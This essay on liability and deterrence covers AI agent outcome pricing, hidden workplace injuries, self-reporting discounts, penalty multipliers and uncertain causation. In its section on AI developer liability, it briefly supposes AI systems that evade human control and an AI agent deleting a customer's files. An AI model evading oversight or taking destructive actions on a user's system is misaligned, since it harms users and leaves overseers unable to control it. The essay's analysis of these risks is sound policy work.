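Some companies that sell AI agents for customer service have recently adopted outcome-based pricing, charging for each customer query the agent resolves instead of for each employee who uses the software. Sista AI, which sells AI agents, lists 2026 prices of $0.50 at HubSpot, $0.99 for Intercom's agent Fin, and roughly $1.50 to $2.00 at Zendesk. It says pure outcome-based pricing is still uncommon outside customer support and sales.

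*Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*, from the newsletter The Pricing Conundrum, argues that the hard part of charging this way is agreeing on what proves that a query was resolved. According to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom charges only if the customer confirms that the answer worked. But Intercom has also counted a query as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, though that customer may have given up. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then uses an AI model to judge whether the conversation ended well. The payment therefore depends on an evaluator that the seller runs.

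My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026) objects that sellers control the definition of success and charge for results that the buyer's own work made possible. My AskAI sells a competing service and charges by usage, so it has a reason to complain, but its second point is the same weakness economists found in the job-training targets. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 queries and bills for 600 at $0.99 each, or $594. If 150 of those 600 customers gave up and another 200 would have found the answer on the company's help page, the agent helped 250 people, and the buyer paid about $2.38 for each.

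A flat price also favours easy queries. The seller earns as much when its agent tells someone when a parcel will arrive as when it sorts out a disputed bill, so the seller has little reason to improve the agent at the second task. Salesforce's flat price of $2 per conversation was a problem for buyers too, because they paid as much for a simple order check as for a complicated complaint. Salesforce then introduced a price of $0.10 per action, which is closer to paying for activity than for results.

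Buyers could measure results better by sending a random share of queries to human staff and comparing how many customers from each group come back with the same problem within a week. This would count the customers who gave up and later returned, and it would show what the agent adds. But the buyer would have to keep enough staff to answer those queries, which may not be worth it to check a 99-cent charge.

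## Do harm-based sanctions lead people to hide harm?

A harm-based sanction applies only to harm that someone discovers. A party can therefore pay less either by preventing harm or by hiding it, and if it cares only about money, it will do whichever is cheaper.

In a hypothetical warehouse, ten workers a year hurt their backs, and each compensation claim adds $5,000 to the employer's insurance premiums. Lifting equipment that costs $15,000 a year would prevent four of the injuries and save $20,000 in premiums, so it is worth buying. But suppose the employer can instead spend $4,000 on a staff prize for years with few claims, and the workers then keep quiet about four injuries in ten. The prize also saves $20,000. Once it is in place, the equipment would save only $12,000, because only 60 percent of the injuries it prevents would have led to claims. That is less than the equipment costs, so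 the employer pays for the prize and doesn't buy the equipment.

Claims fall from ten to six whether the employer buys the equipment or the prize. Anyone who looks only at claims will think the warehouse has become safer, but with the prize, ten people still hurt their backs. Managers also can't learn from injuries they never hear about, so hiding harm removes the information that harm-based sanctions are supposed to provide.

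### Premiums that follow a firm's record

Many insurers and public compensation boards use experience rating, which means they charge employers more after many claims. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* followed 21,558 firms in Ontario from 1998 to 2007 and found that claims fell after the province strengthened experience rating in 2004. In California, WCIRB, which collects insurers' data, found that claims fell 17 percent more among employers who had newly become subject to experience rating than among similar employers who had not.

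Both studies counted claims, so they can't show whether injuries fell or workers just reported fewer of them. The Ontario results include a fall in claims for permanent impairment, which is hard to hide, and this suggests some real improvement. But claims were already falling before 2004, and the researchers suspect that firms may have concentrated on managing claims and costs. Underreporting is less likely to explain Moore and Viscusi's finding that insurance premiums reduce deaths at work, because few employers can conceal a death.

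Comparing minor with serious injuries gives a better test. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* includes a study by Rautiainen and colleagues of an insurance premium incentive for farms. Claims fell, but injuries that kept people from work for 30 days or more did not. Farmers may have stopped reporting small injuries to protect their premiums, or they may have prevented only small injuries, though it isn't obvious why an incentive would have that effect.

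### Pressure and prizes

British Columbia, Canada, prohibits employers from discouraging compensation claims. The Institute for Work & Health (IWH, 2021) surveyed 699 people there who reported a work-related injury or illness in the previous three years. About 13 percent said that their employer had asked them not to report lost time or had threatened them with repercussions if they did. Some of them claimed anyway, and only 3.7 percent of the sample had lost at least two days of work and did not claim because of pressure from their employer or fear of getting into trouble.

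Many more injuries went unclaimed for other reasons. Of the workers who lost two or more days, 54 percent filed no claim. The most common reasons they gave were that they didn't know they were entitled to benefits or how to apply, and that claiming wasn't worth the trouble. About one in seven mentioned pressure from an employer or colleagues. That figure may be slightly low, because another 7 percent said their employer had told them they weren't eligible, which IWH did not count as pressure. Even without suppressing claims, an employer can save money when its workers don't know their rights.

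About 41 percent of employers whose workers reported claim suppression offered bonuses for accident-free periods, compared with 6 percent of other employers. When a whole crew loses its bonus after one accident, colleagues have a reason to press an injured worker to stay silent. But employers who already want fewer claims may also be more likely to offer bonuses.

*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in and around St. Louis and Chicago, who were asked how often workers at their current sites reported injuries. Where employers disciplined injured workers, 24 percent of apprentices answered "always" or "most of the time", compared with 48 percent elsewhere. Only 70 apprentices worked at sites that disciplined the injured, but the difference is large enough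 that chance is an unlikely explanation. Reporting was about a quarter more common where employers rewarded individuals or crews for avoiding injury than at other sites, which casts doubt on the idea that prizes always discourage reporting. However, companies that offer prizes may take safety more seriously in general, and they were also more likely to coach workers on safe behaviour.

Other insurers bear some of the cost of hidden injuries. Fifteen percent of the carpenters knew colleagues who had used private health insurance to pay for treatment of a work injury. Most of them said workers who claimed compensation were unpopular with employers or risked losing their jobs, and almost a third said using private insurance helped keep the employer's premiums low.

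### Who counts the injuries?

American statistics on workplace injuries come from a survey of employers, who copy the figures from their own injury logs. Michigan also collects records from hospitals, emergency departments and clinics, and according to CDC's *Work-Related Amputations*, this count doesn't depend on whether an employer knew of an injury or wrote it down. For 2006 to 2012, Michigan's medical records show 4,140 work-related amputations, while the federal estimate for the state was 1,770.

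Other injuries are easier to miss than a lost finger. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that matched individual cases between an employer survey and workers' compensation records in six states. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost work time, and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. Around 69,000 appeared in neither.

Some employers fail to record injuries because they misunderstand the rules or never hear about the injury, but there is also direct evidence of pressure to underreport. Employers don't have to record an injury that needs only first aid, so less thorough treatment can keep it off the log. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, examined the accuracy of these logs in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) and surveyed health practitioners who treat workers. According to a summary in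 the trade publication Reliable Plant, more than a third had been pressured to give insufficient treatment so that nobody would have to record the injury. One described a manager who took a worker from clinic to clinic until someone certified that first aid was enough.

Workers also have their own reasons for not reporting injuries. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed twenty American studies in which between 20 and 91 percent of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or a compensation programme. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different conditions, from back pain to needle injuries. Common reasons for not reporting included fear, paperwork and the belief that getting hurt is part of the job. Removing the employer's incentive to hide harm would therefore reveal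 only some of these injuries.

### The advantages of not knowing

Suppressing a claim hides a harm that somebody already knows about, but a firm can also avoid finding out whether its product is dangerous. If it tests the product and discovers a danger, injured people can use the results to show that the product hurt them and that the firm knew it might. In 1997 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described avoiding this knowledge as "choosing ignorance".

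Suppose a manufacturer has sold a cleaning product for years, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is toxic. If it is, it has already done $100 million of harm and will do another $50 million unless the firm withdraws it. Withdrawing it would cost the firm $10 million in lost profit. A $1 million test would show whether the product is toxic. The test has an expected net benefit to society of $11 million.

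If victims could prove the cause of their illness only a tenth of the time without the test, the firm would expect to pay $4.5 million under strict liability. If it runs the test and the results reach court, every past victim can prove the cause, and the firm's expected cost rises to $34 million, including the test and lost profit, so it is better off not testing. But if victims could always prove the cause without the firm's help, not testing would cost the firm $45 million, and it would run the test. Strict liability therefore encourages firms to investigate when harm is easy to trace, but discourages them when the investigation would supply the proof that victims lack.

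### Discounts for owning up

One remedy is to charge people less if they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how large the discount should be. Let s be the penalty for someone who stays silent and gets caught, p the probability of getting caught, and r the penalty for someone who reports. A party that cares only about its expected costs will report if

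r ≤ ps

If the state sets r equal to ps, or slightly below it, people gain nothing by staying silent. The expected penalty for the harmful act also stays the same, so the discount doesn't encourage more of it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms spill a pollutant, and an agency inspects a fifth of all firms and fines each polluter it finds $50,000. A polluter expects to pay $10,000. If the agency offers to accept $10,000 from any firm that reports a spill, all 100 have reason to report. The agency collects the same $1 million on average, but it learns about 100 spills instead of 20 and has fewer firms left to inspect. Early reports may also let someone clean up a spill before it spreads.

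The discount in this example is 80 percent. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even when the chance of punishment is well below one, so many offenders have little reason to come forward. A firm that knows its chance of detection is 5 percent expects to pay $2,500 if it stays silent, so it will reject the $10,000 offer. Some firms also don't know they have done anything to report.

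Private lawsuits can also discourage reporting. The agency can reduce its own fine, but it usually can't stop the neighbours from suing. If the discount leaves a firm indifferent between reporting and staying silent, the prospect of one extra lawsuit is enough to keep it quiet.

Aviation goes further by protecting people who report. Since 1976 NASA has run a system to which American pilots and other aviation workers can send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, so the system mostly collects near misses, which are small or averted harms that reveal the risk of a much larger one. Waiving these penalties does little to weaken deterrence, because a near miss leaves no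 victim to compensate. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can reveal a hazard without showing how common it is.

A government can also punish concealment more severely than the harm itself. Many hit-and-run laws make it a crime to leave an accident without reporting it, even if the driver did nothing wrong before the crash. This works partly because police who find a damaged car or an injured pedestrian know there is a driver to look for. An unfiled compensation claim leaves much less to investigate. If inspectors detected 2 percent of the claims the warehouse owner suppressed, the penalty for each detected claim would have to exceed $250,000 to outweigh the $5,000 saved on every suppressed claim.

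In British Columbia the prohibition seems to have done little. Paul Petrie, a former vice-chair of the province's workers' compensation appeal tribunal, found enforcement "virtually non-existent" (MacLeod, 2025, *WorkSafeBC Failures Major Embarrassment Report*). At least for injuries that need a doctor, independent medical records like those Michigan uses look more promising than a larger fine, because the employer doesn't control the records.

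### Would liability make AI developers keep quiet?

Ramakrishnan considers these incentives especially worrying for frontier AI. Most of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies that build the models, and some of the worst risks, such as systems that evade human control, are still poorly understood. If liability discourages those companies from investigating and disclosing what they find, governments and outside researchers have few other ways to learn about the risks.

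The journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, point out that AI executives have said openly that their technology is dangerous, and that plaintiffs can quote them to show that a harm was foreseeable. They predict that company lawyers will push for less candour. They also give the opposing view that a record of warning people and reducing risks could help the defence. Neither the prediction nor the opposing view is evidence of what companies have done.

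Supporters of strict liability can reply that victims wouldn't need to prove fault, so a developer that finds and fixes a flaw would have less reason to fear that its own records will be used against it. This is true of records that show carelessness, but records can also show that a model caused the harm, which is most of what a victim has to prove under strict liability.

How much the reply helps therefore depends on how easily victims can trace the harm. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the cause may be plain from the customer's own system. A developer that never looked for the flaw pays as much as one that looked and failed to fix it, so it gains nothing from ignorance. But if hackers use a model in a cyberattack, tracing the harm may depend on how the model was released. If they reached it through the developer's servers, the model may be identifiable from usage logs. If the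 developer had published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, victims might never find out which model the hackers used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier form of release. A court might hold that choice against the developer under a negligence rule, but strict liability does not offset the incentive in this way.

Strict liability could also reduce what the public learns from lawsuits, because plaintiffs who don't have to prove fault have less reason to investigate a company's conduct. Ramakrishnan cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that negligence suits make plaintiffs examine a company's internal deliberations and safety procedures, and that the resulting publicity can damage its reputation and prompt regulators to act. In the Raine case, for instance, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned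 safety testing into a week.

The difference between the rules is probably smaller than either argument implies. Juries tend to award more for pain and suffering, and can add punitive damages, when a company has behaved badly. Plaintiffs would therefore still look for misconduct under strict liability, which would preserve some of the publicity that Jacob and Shapira value. A developer's records could also still be used against it. The developer most exposed would be one that finds a serious risk, can't fully remove it and releases the model anyway, because its own tests would show that it knew.

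Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers who lose a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. The first version depends on victims winning their case, which the developer's silence may have made impossible. The second is easier to apply because a court can check whether a company hired investigators, though someone still has to judge whether they were competent and independent. Either version would add a penalty for the developer's conduct to the penalty for the harm.

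*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for others, modelled on NASA's. The many businesses that use AI agents would be easier to keep anonymous than the companies that build the underlying models. By the report's count, three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so readers could often guess which one had reported a frontier model's failure.

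## Can larger penalties make up for harm that goes undetected?

A government that can't detect every harm can raise the penalties for those it does detect. If injurers pay after only one accident in four, quadrupling each payment brings the average back to what it would be if they always paid. Four is the penalty multiplier here, the factor by which a penalty rises to make up for undetected cases. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, traces the idea to the Enlightenment reformers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. The idea owes much of its place in modern economics to Becker's (1974) *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968.

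### Dividing the harm by the chance of paying

Let h be the harm from an accident, q the probability that the accident leads to a payment, and P the size of that payment. For each accident it causes, the injurer expects to pay qP. This equals the harm if

P = h/q

For $1 million of harm and a one-in-four chance of paying, P is $4 million. In Shavell's model of precaution, a strictly liable injurer facing a penalty of P minimises x + p(x)qP, which equals x + p(x)h, so it again chooses the right amount of care. The haulage firm skipped both precautions when it bore only 26 percent of the harm. It would take both again if it owed about $385,000 for each $100,000 accident that led to a payment.

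In an American lawsuit, compensation covers h, so punitive damages would have to supply the remaining h/q − h, or $3 million in the first example. Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 article *Punitive Damages* argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

A multiplier matters less under a negligence rule, where even low damages kept the haulage firm checking its brakes. Craswell points out that if firms are certain to avoid liability by meeting a clear standard, all penalties large enough to make them meet it work equally well.

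Becker showed that the same arithmetic can favor very large fines and very little enforcement. Police, judges and juries cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders care only about the average payment, the state can halve the chance of catching them, double the fine, and save money without causing more crime. It can repeat this until it catches almost nobody and ruins the few it does catch. Becker suggested that such savings help explain why England and similar countries punished convicts so harshly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries while catching few offenders. He also argued against going to this extreme because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. If a $4 million penalty caused q to fall from 25 to 15 percent for this reason, the injurer would expect to pay only $600,000 for $1 million of harm.

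### Estimating the cases nobody saw

To apply the formula, a court with one case in front of it has to estimate how many similar harms led to no payment. Mistakes matter most when q is small, so the formula is least reliable for well-hidden harms, which need the largest multipliers. Suppose the true chance of paying for $1 million of harm is 1 percent and the court puts it at 2 percent. The penalty will be $50 million when it should be $100 million. If the true chance is 50 percent and the court puts it at 51 percent, the penalty will be only about $40,000 too low.

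Independent counts of harm can help set the size of the penalty. In Michigan, medical records showed far more work-related amputations than employers' own logs did, so a penalty based on those logs would need a multiplier of about 2.3 to make up for the unlogged cases.

Based on the New York malpractice study, damages would have to be about 67 times the patient's loss to make up for negligent injuries that never led to a claim, even if every injured patient who filed a claim had won. But most claims in that study did not concern negligent injuries, so a doctor who had done nothing wrong could owe that multiple too.

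### A larger reward for hiding

The formula also takes q as fixed, though an injurer can often change it. Suppose a firm can cut its chance of paying from 25 to 20 percent by spending $100,000 to destroy records or route waste through a middleman. Under a $1 million penalty, this lowers its expected payment by only $50,000, so the firm has no reason to do it. Under a $4 million penalty, it lowers the expected payment by $200,000, so the firm goes ahead. If the court then raises the penalty to $5 million, cutting the chance by another five points saves $250,000. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can spend money to avoid being caught and found that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best in that case, contrary to Becker's extreme case.

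Good behaviour can also lower the chance of having to pay, and a multiplier may then reward it too much. In Craswell's example, a firm has a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. It can alter its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million, which reduces the expected harm to society by $10,000. If the firm pays after a quarter of leaks regardless of what it does, the alteration saves it only $2,500 in expected penalties, and a multiplier of four raises that saving to $10,000.

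But the authorities may be less inclined to prosecute a firm that is trying to behave well. If the alteration also cuts the chance of paying from 25 to 10 percent, the firm's expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000 without any multiplier. That $10,000 saving equals the reduction in expected harm, so the firm already has the right incentive. With a multiplier of four, the alteration would save the firm $40,000, so it might spend $35,000 to prevent $10,000 of expected harm.

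A court could avoid this by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant, using four for the careless firm, which changed nothing, and ten for the careful firm, which made the alteration. Both would then have the right incentives, but the careless firm would pay $24 million for its leak and the careful firm would pay $50 million for a smaller one. Few judges would want to defend that result. Craswell concludes that the traditional multiplier is clearly useful only in a fairly small set of cases.

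This second problem should be smaller under strict liability, because a court that doesn't examine how much care a firm took has less opportunity to be lenient towards careful firms. But strict liability doesn't weaken the incentive to hide harm.

### Penalties too large to pay

A firm worth $2 million can't pay a $4 million penalty. If it has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, it expects to lose at most $500,000, half of the $1 million in harm it does. The formula works only if the firm is worth at least h/q, so if only one harm in fifty is detected, a firm that does $1 million of harm must be worth at least $50 million. Multiplying the fine for the Kepone pollution would have changed nothing, because the company that owed it had almost no money. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses partly responds to this limit, since a company can still pay after a near miss.

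People who can pay a large penalty may still dislike the risk of owing it. Shavell notes in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) that someone indifferent to risk treats a 10 percent chance of owing $100,000 like a certain bill for $10,000, but the gamble deters a risk-averse person more than the bill would. A multiplier that is right on average can therefore make a self-employed driver too cautious, or put him out of business, while leaving a large company's incentives about right.

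### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Research on crime suggests that doubling the chance usually has the larger effect. Durlauf and Nagin find little evidence that more severe punishments deter strongly, but very substantial evidence that more certain ones do. Nagin concludes more narrowly in *Deterrence* that deterrence comes from the certainty of being caught rather than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by Nagin, warns that even draconian punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between its likelihood and its severity.

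Becker knew of similar findings and inferred, oddly, that offenders enjoy risk. In his model, they must if a 10 percent rise in the chance of conviction deters them more than a 10 percent rise in the penalty. A more ordinary explanation is that many offenders don't know the penalties, or care little about the later years of a long sentence.

That explanation also limits what the research can show about penalties on companies. Most of the research concerns police and prison. The tenth year of a sentence is a long way off when someone decides whether to commit a burglary, but a company that owes $4 million owes all of it at once, and its lawyers can look up the penalty beforehand. Larger penalties may well deter companies more than longer sentences deter burglars. But a company responds to what it believes its chance of paying is. If the real chance is 25 percent and its managers think it is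 5 percent, a $4 million penalty deters them only as much as a certain penalty of $200,000.

### Bedbugs in Room 504

Richard Posner, who had helped found the economic analysis of accident law, later applied the multiplier as a federal appeals judge. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.* (Posner, 2003), he upheld awards to a brother and sister bitten by bedbugs at a Motel 6 in Chicago. In 1998 the motel's exterminator had found bedbugs in several rooms and offered to spray every room for $500, but the motel refused. Two years later, guests were demanding refunds, a district manager had rejected a plan to close the building for spraying, and desk clerks had been told to call the insects "ticks". The motel gave the pair Room 504, which was listed in its records as not to be rented until treated.

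The jury gave each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Posner gave several reasons for upholding the award. One was the multiplier, under which a wrongdoer "caught" only half the time should pay twice as much when it is. Another was that compensation alone was too small to justify a lawsuit, especially against a company with a net worth of $1.6 billion that fought hard over modest sums. He added that the city could have revoked the hotel's licence, which would have cost the hotel more than the award.

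The multiplier alone does not come close to justifying the figure. A wrongdoer caught half the time would owe each guest $10,000 in total, but this hotel owed $191,000. The formula gives that sum only if about one bitten guest in 38 recovered their loss. That could be true, since most guests who complained seem to have received no more than a refund, but Posner's opinion does not estimate the share who recovered. He called the precise number arbitrary and noticed that the total came to $1,000 for each of the hotel's 191 rooms.

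The $500 offer also poses a problem for the theory. Even without a multiplier, a 10 percent chance of paying a single guest $5,000 would have made spraying worthwhile. Either the motel's managers thought a successful lawsuit was less likely than that, or no one did the calculation.

### Constitutional limits

American courts generally require reckless, malicious or similarly bad conduct before they allow punitive damages. Calandrillo (2012) argues that deterrence does not justify this requirement. A firm that has escaped liability by luck should pay extra even if its behaviour was not egregious, while an outrageous act that was certain to be detected may not call for extra damages. The requirement conflicts most with deterrence under strict liability. A careful blaster can owe compensation for every accident that victims trace to him, but he avoids punitive damages because he was careful,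 so he pays nothing for the accidents they never trace.

The U.S. Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996, a buyer in Alabama had discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. A jury awarded him $4 million in punitive damages, while a jury in an identical case awarded none. He put his loss at $4,000, and BMW had sold about 1,000 repainted cars as new across the country, so the award roughly equaled the harm to all the buyers together. This is almost a textbook use of the multiplier, with a count of undetected cases taken from the company's own records.

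Alabama's highest court cut the award to $2 million because the jury should not have counted sales in other states, some of which allowed BMW's practice. The U.S. Supreme Court then held that even $2 million, 500 times the buyer's loss, was far too much. It declined to set a numerical limit, but told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what civil or criminal penalties the same conduct could bring. It also said that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. BMW had sold 14 of the cars in Alabama, for a total loss of $56,000 at $4,000 per car. Alabama's court eventually reduced the award to $50,000.

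*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) tightened the limit. An insurer owed a couple $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. Utah's highest court had relied partly on testimony that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 such cases. Taken literally, the formula would multiply the $1 million by 50,000, for a total of $50 billion. The Supreme Court said that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm to this couple, and that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional.

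Punitive damages of nine times the harm bring the total payment to ten times the harm, enough to make up for a chance of paying as low as 10 percent. The Court also suggested that four times the harm might be close to the limit, which would make up for a chance only as low as 20 percent. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. The formula h/q − h measures those people's losses, so American juries now have little room to apply it openly.

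### Would jurors want to apply it?

Most people seem not to think about punishment this way. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) asked 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix to set punitive damages in three injury cases with $200,000 in compensation. They told participants that companies ended up paying in 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such cases.

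| Chance that the company pays | Punitive damages under the formula | Typical award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1,012,000 |

In this experiment, which Exxon also funded, the awards rose slightly as payment became more likely. The formula requires the opposite, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

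The participants weren't told to use the odds, so they may not have seen why the odds mattered. This explanation is less convincing in light of a second study, of 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, where first-year courses teach deterrence theory. Three-quarters opposed higher tax penalties in Utah to make up for a shortage of tax agents there, though some may have objected mainly to treating Utah and California differently. About 84 percent disagreed with a judge who cancelled punitive damages against a reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to receive compensation. Schkade and colleagues suggest that a government that wants to use multipliers should have agencies set the penalties instead of juries.

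### Buying detection instead

An agency can also raise q by hiring inspectors or checking records, but this costs money. The only attraction of Becker's alternative, a larger penalty, is that it avoids this expense. If firms are rich, know the odds of being caught and can't easily hide, a larger penalty deters them as well as more inspections would and costs the agency much less.

Suppose that ten firms, each worth $2 million, are each about to cause a spill that would do $1 million of harm. Each could prevent its spill for $600,000. If a firm that spills has a one-in-four chance of having to pay, no penalty can make it expect to lose more than $500,000, so all ten spills happen. If inspections raise the chance to one in two, a $2 million penalty makes each firm expect to lose $1 million, and all ten prevent their spills. Prevention costs $6 million and avoids $10 million of harm, so the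 inspections are worth funding if they cost less than $4 million.

The smaller penalty also gives firms less reason to hide spills. Cutting the chance of paying by five percentage points saves a firm $100,000 on average when the penalty is $2 million, but $200,000 when it is $4 million. Inspections also uncover unreported spills that can still be cleaned up, which larger fines alone do not do.

A modest multiplier, perhaps two to four, therefore looks like the better choice against solvent companies when someone has measured the share of harm that goes undetected. Improving detection is better when firms have few assets, when hiding harm costs little, or when so little harm is detected that the multiplier would be a guess. Becker thought that better police technology had reduced the need for severe punishments over the long run. The choice is easiest where records already exist. Comparing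 hospital records of amputations with employers' injury logs costs much less than sending inspectors to every factory, and it also supplies the estimate of q that a multiplier needs.

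## Who pays when the cause is uncertain or shared?

Even after a harm is detected, the victim has to show who caused it before anyone has to pay. The victim usually has to prove that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. This requirement also applies under strict liability. The victim gets full damages if there is a 51 percent chance that the defendant was the cause, but nothing if the chance is 49 percent. Lord Phillips acknowledged in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) that some defendants therefore pay for harm they did not cause, while others pay nothing for harm they did cause.

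### Forty extra cancers

Suppose 100 people a year in a town develop a certain cancer, and the number rises to 140 after a chemical plant opens. The plant causes 40 of the cases, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 100. The chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is 40/140, or about 29 percent. No patient can show that the plant probably caused their cancer, so the plant pays nothing.

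If the number had risen to 210, the chance would be 110/210, or about 52 percent. All 210 patients could then recover in full, including 100 whom the plant never harmed, because the plant becomes liable once it more than doubles the risk.

One alternative is to pay every patient in proportion to the probability that the plant caused the illness. Let a be the number of cases the plant adds, b the number that would have happened anyway, and h the harm from each. Each patient receives

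ah/(a + b)

There are a + b patients, so the plant pays ah in total, which equals the harm it did. If each cancer does $1 million of harm, the two rules compare as follows.

| Cases a year | Caused by the plant | Chance for each patient | Plant pays under the threshold | Plant pays in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 40 | 29% | $0 | $40 million |
| 210 | 110 | 52% | $210 million | $110 million |

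*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) uses a theoretical model to show how a threshold can distort behaviour. In the first row of the table, the plant would save nothing by preventing all 40 cancers, however cheaply it could do so. In the second row, preventing ten cancers would bring the total down to 200 and eliminate the plant's entire $210 million bill, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent $10 million of harm. Under proportional liability, the plant saves $1 million for each cancer it prevents.

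Proportional liability achieves this by giving up accuracy in individual cases. With 140 cases, each patient receives about $286,000, which is far too little for the 40 whom the plant made ill and a windfall for the other 100. These errors add up to about $57 million, compared with $40 million if the plant pays nothing. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, reports a proof by Kaye that a 50 percent threshold always minimizes the sum of such errors. But the proof leaves out incentives. The plant's behaviour depends on its total bill, and under proportional liability the overpayments and underpayments cancel out.

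Proportional liability also brings more claims to court, and each one requires an estimate of the exact probability. Levmore adds that a threshold gives victims a stronger reason to look for evidence, since they get nothing without it. This helps only when there is evidence to find, and the townspeople's tumours may show no trace of their cause.

### Two hundred makers of one drug

For several decades, American doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer ten or more years after birth. One daughter, Judith Sindell, knew which drug her mother had taken but not which of about 200 manufacturers had made it.

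California's highest court had dealt with a simpler case in 1948, when two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. It held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. But with 200 possible manufacturers, the few companies that Sindell had sued might all have been innocent. The court therefore created market-share liability in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). If a victim sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug her mother might have taken, each pays the fraction of her damages that matches its share of sales. A company can avoid liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills, and one had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

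Under the ordinary test, a company with 40 percent of sales would never pay, because it would never be the probable cause of any one injury. Market-share liability makes it pay 40 percent of every loss, which in total should come close to the harm its own pills did. The court achieved this by no longer requiring proof that a particular company's pills injured a particular victim, so companies pay women who never took their product.

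Sales are a poor guide to harm when some products are safer than others. Suppose a company with 20 percent of sales improves its product and prevents $1 million of harm. Its bill falls by only $200,000, because its competitors share the rest of the saving. This problem did not arise for DES, which every company made from the same formula. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, criticizes courts for requiring products to be perfectly interchangeable, which has limited the rule to very few products. Frontier AI models would not meet this requirement, since they differ in their abilities and safeguards.

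### Several employers and one disease

Breathing in asbestos fibres can cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that usually appears decades later. A worker who had breathed asbestos in several jobs could not prove which employer's fibres had made him ill, so under the ordinary test of causation no employer was liable. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, changed this in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002). The worker now had to show only that an employer had wrongly exposed him to asbestos and materially increased his risk of the disease.

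This rule does not require proof that the defendant caused the harm. Lord Bingham acknowledged this but thought it worse to leave victims with nothing. He also pointed out that, under the old test, an employer could have avoided liability by hiring only people who had already breathed too much asbestos elsewhere.

In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords then had to decide how much each employer owed. The usual rule for a single injury with several causes is joint and several liability, under which everyone who caused the injury owes the victim the full amount, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. One of the victims, Mr Patterson, had worked for four employers who exposed him to asbestos. Two of them accounted for 83 percent of his exposure time, but they and their insurers were insolvent. Under joint and several liability, his family could have claimed the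 full amount from either of the other two, each of which accounted for about 8 percent.

The judges decided by four to one that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Lord Hoffmann compared employers to people who hold different numbers of tickets in a raffle. Under this rule, Patterson's family would have had to bear the insolvent companies' 83 percent share themselves.

Parliament reversed this part of the decision for mesothelioma within the year, so victims can again recover full damages from any liable employer. In the 2011 case, Enid Costello's employer had increased her exposure by 18 percent over what she breathed from the general environment. The employer was liable for the full damages, although there was only about a 15 percent chance that her job caused the disease if risk rises in proportion to exposure.

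### Suing whoever can pay

Joint and several liability encourages victims to sue the richest party, even if it caused little of the harm. Lord Hoffmann warned that a solvent company in effect guarantees the debts of companies that have gone bankrupt or disappeared. California's highest court had refused in 1988 to apply joint liability to makers of the drug DES for a similar reason, since what a company paid would depend on its wealth rather than its likely responsibility.

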